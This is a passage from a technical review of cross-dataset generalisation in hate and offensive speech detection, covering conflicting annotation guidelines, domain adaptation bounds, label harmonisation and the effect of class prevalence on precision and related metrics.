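AbuseEval gives a value for d because it uses the same texts as OLID. Of the 13,240 training tweets, 4,400 are offensive in OLID, and Caselli and colleagues labelled 1,651 of those not abusive. No tweet changed from not offensive to abusive, probably because the team reconsidered only the offensive ones. This gives d = 1,651/13,240, or 12.5%, so a perfect detector of offensive tweets is 87.5% accurate at detecting abusive ones.

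Accuracy understates the conflict because most tweets are harmless under both definitions. The detector flags 4,400 tweets, of which 2,749 are abusive, so its precision is 62%. Its F1 is 0.77 on the abusive class and 0.91 on the other, for a macro average of 0.84. If only 3% of tweets were offensive, and the same share of offensive tweets were abusive as here, the accuracy ceiling would rise to 98.9% but precision would stay at 62%.

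The ceiling is exact only for a classifier that follows the first guidelines perfectly. A classifier that disagrees with the first guidelines on a fraction e of the texts disagrees with the second on a fraction between |d − e| and d + e. With e = 10% and d = 12.5%, its accuracy under the second guidelines can be anywhere from 77.5% to 97.5%. It reaches 97.5% if all its mistakes are correct under the second guidelines. If its mistakes are unrelated to the differences between the guidelines, its expected error is d + e − 2de, which gives an expected accuracy of 80%.

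### Where the conflict enters the theory

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that combines conflicting labels with differences in the texts. For any classifier h from a class H, such as all linear classifiers on word counts,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error on the target dataset's distribution, and ε_S(h) is its error on the source's, which cross-validation estimates. The middle term measures how much the texts in the two datasets, D_S and D_T, differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and the term is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. Computing it requires no labels, and it is never larger than the total variation distance, which also counts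 differences that no classifier in H can detect.

The last term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two datasets:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

Conflicting guidelines put a lower limit on λ. Suppose both groups label the same texts and disagree on a fraction d of them. On each disputed text, any classifier is wrong under exactly one set of labels, so its two errors add up to at least d, and λ is therefore at least d. For OLID and AbuseEval, λ is at least 0.125, and it equals 0.125 if H contains a classifier that follows either set of guidelines exactly. The middle term is zero because the texts are identical, so for a perfect detector of offensive tweets the bound gives a target error of at most 0.125. The detector's actual target error is 0.125, so the bound is tight in this case.

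The definition of λ also gives a lower limit, because no classifier's errors can add up to less than λ:

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h).

A classifier with a 2% error on the offensive labels must therefore have an error of at least 10.5% on the abusive ones. Fitting the source labels more closely raises this minimum.

Collecting more unlabelled text from the target does not help. In practice, a developer estimates the middle term from m unlabelled texts from each dataset, and this adds a sampling term to the bound:

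4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m].

Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For linear classifiers on 999 features, v is 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the term is 0.08 for a hundred million texts but 0.68 for a million, which makes the bound useless. λ stays at 0.125 in both cases, and estimating it requires some labels from the target.

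Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small. Their example was adapting a spam filter trained on one group's email to a new user, which should work because people mostly agree on what spam is. That expectation is much less safe for abuse and hate speech. Even when the guidelines agree, λ, the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the class can reach on both datasets, can be large if the class is too weak. For instance, a classifier that only counts words will miss most sarcasm, however the guidelines define it.

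### Categories that share a name

Fortuna and colleagues compared whole datasets by averaging the word vectors in each message, averaging the messages in each category, and measuring the distances between categories. "Hate speech" in Davidson's tweets was close to "hate speech" in HatEval and to "identity hate" in the Kaggle comments from Wikipedia, but farther from racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to Kaggle's "toxic" than to Amievalita's "misogynous", although the team had given sexism and misogyny the same standard label because the literature does not clearly distinguish them. "Toxic" in Kaggle and "aggression" in Kumar's Facebook posts, both umbrella terms, were far apart.

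An average of word vectors mostly reflects vocabulary and subject, so these distances combine differences in what each group collected with differences in how it labelled. Waseem and Hovy's racism category was the most uniform. Fortuna and colleagues took this as a sign of a clear definition, but a simpler explanation is that a single account wrote 96% of its tweets.

Labels can be inconsistent even within one dataset. In the Kaggle comments, "insult", "obscene" and "threat" are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 insults, 317 obscene comments and 22 threats that were not labelled "toxic".

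The team also tested how well Perspective API separated each category from the harmless messages in the same dataset. Its F1 for hate speech was higher on Davidson than on HatEval, and lower still on Kaggle. For the broad categories, it did better on Davidson's hateful or offensive tweets than on Kaggle's toxic comments, and worse still on Kumar's aggressive messages. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that differing definitions make most of the datasets incompatible.

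The F1 scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the share of positives also varies greatly between datasets. About 83% of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.91 on that class. The same program would get 0.18 on the Kaggle comments, about 10% of which are toxic.

A larger study by the same team, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize…?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2021), tested classifiers on datasets they were not trained on. The team trained 1,698 classifiers on nine datasets with standardised labels. Classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" labels transferred better than those trained on "hate speech".

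Classifiers trained on broad labels probably transfer better partly because the broad categories contain the narrow ones. If nearly every hateful post is also toxic, a good toxicity detector will find most of the hate, and its main error will be flagging toxic posts that aren't hateful. A detector trained on sexist tweets has not been trained to recognise racist ones. Broad categories also include more swearing, which classifiers recognise well across datasets. The advantage of a broad label is therefore partly that the task is easier, and a moderator who must act only on hate speech would still get many false alarms.

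### Six notions of a claim

Guidelines also differ on less emotive subjects than hate speech. Feger and colleagues attributed some of the errors in their tests on 17 argument datasets to differing definitions. In an earlier paper, *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (2017), Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues used six datasets that mark the claims in arguments, and one of them studied 50 random claims from each.

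| Dataset | Sentences with a claim | What the claims look like |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 29.6% | Opinions introduced by phrases such as "In my opinion" or "Thus" |
| Short argumentative texts | 24.9% | About half contain "should" |
| Mixed genres, from editorials to court summaries | 19.8% | Plain statements, legal reasoning, reported speech |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 12.5% | Complaints about articles and proposals to change them |
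| LiveJournal comments | 7.9% | Almost anything, including sympathy and a recipe |
| Web debates on education | 5.4% | A clear stance, often without any marker |

*From Daxenberger and colleagues.*

The same two researchers created the LiveJournal and Wikipedia datasets and defined a claim as a subjective statement that anticipates the question "why are you telling me that?" and needs justification. Annotators following this rule marked a casserole recipe as a claim, as well as the two words "A dot" on a Wikipedia talk page. A typical claim in the short argumentative texts is "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere", so a classifier trained on them has no basis for labelling a recipe as a claim.

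The loose definition probably also lowers scores within a dataset. In ten-fold cross-validation on each dataset, a convolutional network had a macro-averaged F1 of 78.6 on the short texts, 60.5 on LiveJournal and 58.6 on the talk pages. Claims are rarer in the last two datasets, which accounts for some of the difference.

To make the datasets comparable, Daxenberger and colleagues had to label every sentence that contained any part of a claim as a claim, because some datasets mark a whole clause and others leave out the word that introduces it. They concluded that the differing notions of a claim harm classification across datasets. They also found that some shared vocabulary helps, and that the choice of training dataset matters a great deal when the target is unknown.

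### The same texts under different instructions

Comparing datasets cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the texts, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which gives them rules that express one view. In its experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset. One group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition.

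Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.2 when annotators gave their personal opinions and about 0.8 when they used the detailed guidelines. With the short definition, it was no higher than for personal opinions. Two datasets whose papers give the same one-sentence definition may therefore differ widely in their labels, because the sentence leaves most of the decision to the annotators.

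Low agreement creates a conflict between datasets even when the guidelines are identical. Suppose 40% of all potential annotators would call a certain post hateful, and each dataset takes the majority of three annotators. The chance that a panel calls the post hateful is

3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ ≈ 0.35,

and two independent panels give it different labels with probability 2(0.35)(0.65), or about 46%. For a post that only 5% of people find hateful, the figure is about 1.4%. The disputed fraction d thus depends on how many borderline posts a group collects as well as on its rules.

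The rule for combining annotators' votes also affects the labels. *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2020) notes that Davidson's team took the majority vote, while a comment in a Fox News dataset was labelled hateful if at least one annotator considered it hateful. With three annotators, the post above would get a positive label with probability 1 − (0.6)³, or 78%, under the one-vote rule and 35% under majority vote. The paper also cites an analysis that questioned 10–15% of the labels in the Kaggle and Davidson datasets, so some disputed labels are probably mistakes under any guidelines.

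Descriptive datasets suit research on how opinions vary, but *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets exist to train yes-or-no classifiers and should therefore have stricter, prescriptive guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a platform that wants to detect only explicit hate against sexual minorities. A dataset labelled under loose rules would be unsuitable because its positive cases also include implicit hate.

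Even the layout of the labelling screen changes the labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset for hate speech and for offensive language. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, but they were randomly assigned to five versions of the task, each of which collected three labels per tweet.

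| Version | Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

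*Share of labels that were positive, from Kern and colleagues.*

The share of hate speech differed by up to 6.7 percentage points. Kern and colleagues then took the majority label for each tweet in each version and measured agreement between versions with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language but only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The team did not repeat any version with new annotators, so these figures also include the ordinary disagreement between two panels of three annotators.

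Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets, then tested each classifier on the other 750 tweets, using the labels from all five versions. Classifiers did no better on labels from their own version, as they would be expected to if the layouts had created conflicting definitions. On the pooled test labels, ROC AUC ranged from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech and from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language, depending on which version supplied the training labels.

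The models' predictions for hate speech also agreed with each other more closely (alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels they were trained on did. Training on thousands of labels seems to average out much of the noise. Scores depended more on which version supplied the test labels than on which supplied the training labels. For example, scores for offensive language were lower on labels from version D, where annotators answered that question last and may have been tired.

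Changing the layout therefore has a much smaller effect than changing the definition. It moves labels up or down and adds noise, but the classifier still ranks tweets in nearly the same order.

### What label harmonisation hides

Researchers who combine datasets with different labels must first map the labels onto one common set, a step called label harmonisation. The common set usually has two classes, and the mapping determines which class each intermediate category belongs to.

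Davidson's dataset labels tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026), a study of how to adapt classifiers to new datasets, converts these labels to "hate" and "not hate". It counts a tweet as hate if most annotators chose hate speech, or if most chose offensive language and at least one chose hate speech. It excludes tweets that most annotators labelled offensive and none labelled hate speech, and counts a tweet as "not hate" only if most annotators chose "neither".

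Under this mapping, 69.8% of the "hate" cases have the majority label "offensive". The researchers acknowledge that their results on Davidson partly measure how well classifiers detect offensive language. The task is also easier because the negative class contains no tweets that most annotators found offensive. A classifier that had learned only to recognise swearing would do well.

The ceiling calculation shows how much the mapping from votes to labels can affect accuracy. About 52.6% of the tweets in the mapped test set are labelled hate, and 69.8% of those have that label only because of a single minority vote for hate speech. These tweets make up about 37% of the test set. A second team that counted only majority decisions for hate speech as positive would label them negative. A classifier that matched the second team's labels perfectly would then be only about 63% accurate on the first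 team's labels, although both teams started from the same tweets and votes.

Shubeli and colleagues treated the equivalent category differently in HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. They excluded every post whose majority label was "offensive" and counted posts without a majority as "not hate". A post with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate" would therefore count as a positive case in the other dataset but be excluded from HateXplain, even though a results table would label the positive class "hate" for both.

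Merging labels into one broad class avoids such decisions but requires deciding which labels belong in it. Fortuna and colleagues combined Davidson's hate speech and offensive language as "toxicity", but kept Kumar's aggression separate because it includes subtle attacks that the toxicity labels do not mention. To know what a cross-dataset score measures, a reader needs the label mapping and the share of positives that each original label contributes.

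### Putting the definition in the prompt

A fine-tuned classifier learns a definition of each label from its training data and applies that definition to any new dataset. A developer who prompts a language model can instead write the target dataset's definition into the prompt, and if the model followed it, the ceiling of 1 − d would no longer apply.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much the definition of hate speech matters. They collected 20 definitions, most of them from research papers and two written by chatbots. They split these into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack, a list of protected characteristics or a statement that hate can be implicit, and built new definitions from these elements. They gave the new definitions to three open models, along with 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. HateCheck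 contains written test sentences, Learning from the Worst contains examples that people wrote to be difficult, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real social media posts.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 84.8 → 76.7 | 78.6 → 75.1 | 72.2 → 76.0 |
| Learning from the Worst | 72.1 → 73.9 | 56.1 → 53.8 | 61.0 → 62.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 → 74.2 | 79.1 → 77.1 | 74.2 → 74.8 |

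*Macro-averaged F1 without any definition, and with the dataset's own definition in the prompt, from Melis and colleagues.*

The dataset's own definition raised the score in four of the nine cases and lowered it in five. It raised every Flan-T5 score and lowered every Mistral score. Other definitions changed the scores as much. For example, Mistral's score on HateCheck ranged from 73.9 to 81.7 depending on which elements Melis and colleagues added to the basic definition.

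Specific elements of the definition did reduce the errors they were expected to reduce. When the definition excluded attacks on a person's character or opinions, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless HateCheck sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Some errors seem impossible to correct with a definition. Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, such as one that calls people who say "I hate gay people" bigots.

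The experiment only partly tests whether a prompt can resolve a conflict between guidelines, because Melis and colleagues chose datasets whose definitions share the same core. Llama-3's high score on HateCheck without any definition also suggests that it had seen the dataset in training, in which case adding a definition could only hurt its performance. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model may follow a definition more faithfully. The results do show that a developer needs labelled examples to check whether a model follows a definition.

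### A foreign dataset that beat the native one

A classifier trained on data labelled under different guidelines can outperform one trained on the target dataset itself. Caselli and colleagues found such a case when they trained separate BERT classifiers on HatEval, OLID and AbuseEval, counting offensive or abusive tweets as hate speech, and tested all three on HatEval's official English test tweets.

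| Training data | Recall on hateful tweets | Recall on other tweets | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 0.950 | 0.254 | 0.514 |
| OLID | 0.712 | 0.402 | 0.528 |
| AbuseEval | 0.510 | 0.672 | 0.591 |

*Means over five runs, from Caselli and colleagues.*

Yin and Zubiaga summarise the explanation as better annotation and a bigger dataset, but Caselli and colleagues used each factor to explain a different gap. They credited size for OLID's small lead over HatEval, and their new labels for AbuseEval's larger lead over OLID. The second comparison is more informative because OLID and AbuseEval have the same tweets and differ only in their labels. Relabelling 12.5% of the training tweets raised F1 on a third dataset by 6.3 points. This fits the ceiling argument, since a definition of abuse that requires a target is closer to hate speech than one that includes any profanity.

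The AbuseEval classifier's advantage over the native classifier, which was trained on HatEval, is less impressive. The native classifier flagged about three quarters of the harmless test tweets, which fits the shift between HatEval's training and test parts that Atapattu and colleagues traced to hashtags such as #buildthatwall. Its low score therefore has little to do with annotation quality. It still had the higher F1 on the hateful class, 0.64 against 0.52 for the AbuseEval classifier. The AbuseEval classifier gained its advantage by flagging fewer tweets, and its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 58% for calling every tweet harmless.

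## What changes when the share of positive cases differs

Suppose a classifier catches 85% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of all other posts. A group tests it on 100,000 posts, 40% of them hateful. It flags 34,000 hateful posts and 6,000 others, so its precision and F1 are both 85%. The group then runs it on 100,000 random posts from a platform where 0.7% are hateful. It finds 595 of the 700 hateful posts and flags 9,930 others. Precision is now 595/10,525, or 5.7%, and F1 is about 11%, although the classifier's error rates on hateful posts and on other posts have not changed.

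| Measure | 40% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| ROC AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Precision | 85% | 5.7% |
| F1 on the hateful class | 85% | 11% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 87.5% | 53% |
| Average precision | 0.93 | 0.35 |

*ROC AUC and average precision depend on the whole ranking. These values assume that the scores of each class follow a normal curve and that the two curves have the same width.*

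Recall uses only the hateful posts and the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the classifier flags) uses only the others, so the mix of the two does not affect them. The same holds for ROC AUC, which compares one post of each kind. Precision depends on the mix. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relationship to predict how the whole precision-recall curve moves when the ratio of positives to negatives changes. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that at the end of the curve where the classifier flags everything, precision equals the share of positive cases.

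Accuracy goes up slightly in the example because the classifier is right more often about ordinary posts than about hateful ones, and ordinary posts now make up nearly the whole sample. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.3% accurate. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.6%.

### Hate speech in a random sample of tweets

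Focused sampling makes hateful posts far more common in research datasets than on the platforms they come from. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how classifiers perform at the natural prevalence of hateful posts. They took all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and for each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in all.

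Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines, and the majority label became the final label. Each team of three practised on batches of 100 posts until its Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. In the main task all three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, although high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every tweet is harmless. On average 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

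The team tested public classifiers for each language, Perspective API's score for attacks on identity, and two small language models prompted to give a label. They ran the same systems on samples from existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known difficulties. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

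| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best system on the random tweets | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.2% | Perspective | 31.6 | 9.1 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | Nigerian classifier | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| English | 0.4% | Perspective | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| United States | 0.5% | Perspective | 58.9 | 12.3 |
| German | 1.0% | German classifier | 64.3 | 19.3 |
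| India | 1.7% | Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 |

*Average precision in per cent for seven of the twelve samples, from Tonneau and colleagues.*

The figures for single samples are uncertain because so few tweets were hateful. The Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets, and its score of 9.1% has a 95% interval of about six points either way. Even so, in all twelve samples, the system that did best on the random tweets had scored higher on the academic datasets. The drop was small only in French, where Perspective went from 40.1% to 37.7%. None of these systems reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time.

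An earlier study, *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in Nigerian tweets. It trained classifiers on 4,012 tweets gathered by keyword and by active learning, of which roughly 28% were hateful. It then tested them on three sets: held-out tweets from the same collection, 1,965 tweets that the models themselves had scored highly (50% hateful), and 29,999 random tweets, of which 49, or 0.16%, were hateful. Average precision over all the models was 74% on the held-out tweets, 82% on the high-scoring tweets and 21% on the random tweets. The best models scored 83% to 90% on the first two sets and 34% on the random one. The paper concludes that the usual evaluation overstates performance at least two-fold. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all three sets, so the first two sets were still useful for choosing between them.

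### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Average precision falls with prevalence even if a classifier ranks posts as well as before, so the drop from 40% to 9.4% cannot all count as generalisation loss. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that context determines whether a measure should depend on prevalence. The 9.4% is the relevant figure for a moderator who has to read the flagged tweets, but it combines the effect of lower prevalence with any loss in ranking ability, so a researcher cannot use it alone to tell whether classifiers perform worse on ordinary tweets than on academic datasets.

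Reweighting would separate them. Suppose an academic dataset is 31% hateful, the figure that *NaijaHate* gives for English datasets. To imitate a prevalence of 0.7%, a researcher counts every negative

[(1 − 0.007)/0.007] × [0.31/(1 − 0.31)] ≈ 64

times and recomputes precision at each threshold as TP/(TP + 64 FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags. The difference between the original average precision and the reweighted one is arithmetic. Any difference between the reweighted score and the score on random tweets comes from the texts, the labels or leakage. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends the same approach in general: estimate recall and the false positive rate well, then compute the precision-recall curve for whatever prevalence is of interest.

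Neither *HateDay* nor *NaijaHate* does this, and both compare raw scores, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Under the normal-curve assumption of the first table, a classifier with an average precision of 59% at 31% prevalence has a ROC AUC of 0.76, and its average precision would be about 2% at 0.4% prevalence. Perspective's average precision fell from 58.9% on the English academic datasets to 10.1% on English tweets, a smaller drop than the change in prevalence alone predicts. The paper's detailed results give 52.9% for the academic datasets, which would lower the prediction further. The best Nigerian model scored 83% on held-out tweets at about 28% prevalence. The same calculation predicts about 8% at 0.16% prevalence, but the model scored 34%.

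This estimate implies that prevalence could explain the whole fall, and that the classifiers ranked random tweets better than they ranked the academic posts. The better ranking is plausible because the negatives in a dataset built from keyword searches resemble hate speech, while most random tweets look nothing like it. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. At such low prevalence, average precision depends on the few negatives with the highest scores, and a normal curve may describe those badly. The academic prevalence is also uncertain, since *HateDay* does not report it. If it were 20%, the prediction for Perspective would be 4%.

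Other results from the same study suggest that the classifiers rank tweets fairly well. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators who read only the 10% of tweets with the highest scores would catch between 70% and 90% of the hateful ones in most samples, though only 40% in Turkish. Catching 70% to 90% while flagging about 10% of the negatives implies a ROC AUC of at least 0.80 to 0.90, unless the ROC curve has an unusual shape. The classifier in the opening example, which flags 10.5% of posts and catches 85% of the hate, therefore fairly represents the best public systems.

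Using such a ranking still means reading a lot of posts. Ten per cent of the day's tweets is 5.1 million posts in English alone, and reading only the top 1% would miss 60% to 80% of the hateful posts in most samples.

The classifiers in these experiments also lose accuracy for reasons other than prevalence. The clearest evidence comes from comparing classifiers on the same random tweets, where prevalence is fixed. In *NaijaHate*, the language model XLM-T had an average precision of 22.5% on the random sample after training on Nigerian tweets, but 0.6% after training on HateXplain, a dataset of mostly American posts. A random ranking would have 0.16%. The classifier trained on HateXplain had scored 84.2% on held-out posts from that dataset. One of its errors on the Nigerian tweets was to give very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because part of it is spelled like an antisemitic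 slur.

Leakage from training data may also have raised some of the academic scores. The academic samples in *HateDay* combine all the existing datasets that the team could find for a language, probably including those used to train the public classifiers. The Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on the academic sample and 3.5% on random tweets, while Perspective scored 65.5% and 11.1%. The Indonesian classifier was probably trained on some of the academic sample, since it led Perspective by 25 points there but trailed it on random tweets.

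### The negatives change as well

The arithmetic so far assumes that a classifier flags the same share of negatives everywhere, but that share depends on what the negatives are. In *HateDay*, offensive tweets, which insult or swear without attacking a group, were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Offensive tweets use much of the same vocabulary as hate speech, so classifiers give them high scores. On average, 32.3% of the 50 top-scored tweets in each sample were offensive. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking.

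Suppose a classifier flags 85% of hateful tweets, 50% of offensive ones and 1% of neutral ones. Out of 100,000 tweets, 700 are hateful. If another 1,750 are offensive, 2.5 times as many, the classifier flags 595 hateful tweets, 875 offensive ones and about 976 neutral ones, for a precision of 24%. If 13,300 are offensive, 19 times as many, it flags the same 595 hateful tweets, 6,650 offensive ones and 860 neutral ones, and precision falls to 7%. Prevalence is 0.7% in both cases, and the classifier flags each kind of tweet at the same rate as before, but its overall false positive rate rises from 1.9% to 7.6%, so ROC AUC would fall too.

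Reweighting positives against negatives cannot correct for this. A researcher would have to weight offensive and neutral posts separately, which requires a dataset that labels them separately and an estimate of how common each is on the platform. Many datasets merge the two, and some count offensive posts as positive.

Neutral tweets also caused false alarms. Some quoted hate speech to report it, and some would have been hateful with a few letters changed. Others were replies whose meaning depended on a conversation the annotators could not see.

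The positive cases also differ from those in research datasets. Political hate made up as much as 66% of hateful tweets (in German), and in two thirds of the samples it was much more common than in academic datasets. For each sample, *HateDay* compared the groups that academic datasets cover with the groups that the hateful tweets attacked. Classifiers performed better when the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76 over the twelve samples). The number of labelled posts available in a language did not correlate significantly with performance.

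This is evidence of real loss, but the twelve samples also differ in prevalence. India had both a close match and the most hate speech, and higher prevalence alone raises average precision. Comparing the match with ROC AUC instead of average precision would have removed that ambiguity.

### Scores and thresholds follow the training data

Prevalence in the training data also matters, because most classifiers learn to output probabilities that reflect the mix of classes they were trained on. When positives are rare in that data, the classifier gives every text a lower score, and fewer texts pass a fixed threshold of 0.5.

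Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko measured this effect by training a classifier on Wikipedia comments and testing it on tweets. They kept all 15,362 toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones, from equal numbers up to about ten normal comments for each toxic one. As they added normal comments, the classifier caught fewer offensive tweets in every category and wrongly flagged fewer normal tweets. Macro-averaged F1 barely changed, from 0.896 with equal numbers to 0.899 with the full dataset. Tripling the training data at a fixed ratio did not change accuracy on either offensive or normal tweets, so the ratio was responsible, not the size.

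If the new prevalence is known, a developer can correct the scores without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is positive are the odds before reading it times a factor for the evidence in the text. Only the first part depends on prevalence. Let p be the classifier's probability for a text, π the prevalence in its training data and π′ the prevalence where it will run. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

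p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] × a, where a = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

which gives

p′ = ap / (ap + 1 − p).

For a classifier trained at 40% prevalence and used at 0.7%, a is about 0.0106. A score of 0.5 becomes 1%, and 0.9 becomes 9%. To flag only posts that are more likely hateful than not, the developer has to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.99. If the developer copied positives to balance the classes, π is the prevalence after copying, because the classifier learned from that mix.

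The correction changes every score but keeps their order, so ROC AUC and average precision stay the same. It does change the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. In the normal-curve example, the new threshold raises precision from 5.7% to about 70% and cuts recall from 85% to about 16%. The threshold with the best F1 lies between the old and new ones and gives about 38%, less than half of the 85% measured at 40% prevalence.

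The formula also makes two assumptions that often fail on a new dataset. The first is that the original scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are positive. The second is that the texts within each class are of the same kind as before, which is not true of a stream with many more offensive posts among its negatives. Fomin's best threshold was 0.01 on two datasets of malicious prompts. Prevalence can explain this on BIPIA, where nearly every prompt is malicious and flagging everything already gives an F1 of 97%. But only 37% of the deepset prompts are malicious, so something about those texts must have lowered the scores.

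When the new prevalence is unknown, a developer can try to infer it from the share q of texts that the classifier flags, since

π′ = (q − F) / (R − F).

In the opening example, q is 10.5%, and the formula returns the correct 0.7%. But when positives are rare, the formula needs very accurate error rates. If the true false positive rate on the new texts were 11% and the developer still assumed 10%, the estimate would be 2%, nearly three times the true share. For rare classes, there is little alternative to labelling a random sample.

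### Whether more positives make better training data

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, merged the labels of four English Twitter datasets into abusive and not abusive, fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, and tested each classifier on held-out tweets from all four. They concluded that classifiers transfer better when trained on datasets with a larger share of positives, and warned that adding harmless posts to make a dataset more realistic may do harm.

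| Trained on | Positive | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | *87.6* | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 83% | 69.3 | *93.5* | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 32% | 60.5 | 75.6 | *93.4* | 74.5 |
| OLID | 33% | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | *77.4* |

*Macro-averaged F1, from Swamy and colleagues. Columns are test datasets, and figures in italics are in-domain scores. The paper gives Davidson's share as 77%, but its own counts of tweets come to 83%.*

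Yin and Zubiaga summarise the performance drops in this experiment as 2 to 30 points, but the full table has a wider range. Relative to the in-domain score on the source dataset, the largest drop is 35 points, for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy and tested on Davidson's tweets. The classifier trained on OLID gains 14 points on Founta's tweets, which are easier to classify than OLID's.

The Davidson classifier supports the conclusion. On Waseem and Hovy, it scores almost 7 points higher than the next best foreign classifier, and its average over the three foreign datasets is 76.4, the highest of the four. But the OLID classifier, trained on 33% positives, averages 75.8, while the Founta classifier, trained on nearly the same share, averages 70.2. On OLID's tweets, the Founta classifier beats the Davidson one by 6 points. The share of positives is between 26% and 33% in every dataset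 except Davidson, so most of the evidence for the claim comes from that one dataset.

The dataset with the lowest share of positive cases, Waseem and Hovy's, also has other problems. Only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still available when Swamy and colleagues downloaded it, so the classifier trained on it learned to detect little except sexism. Davidson's positives are mostly tweets with offensive words, a broad category that transfers well whatever its share.

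Two other studies in the review had similar results. In 2018, Karan and Šnajder found that the two datasets with the highest shares of positives, 57% and 63%, generalised best. The same year, Waseem and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the Davidson dataset did better on the Waseem and Hovy tweets than classifiers trained on those tweets did on the Davidson dataset.

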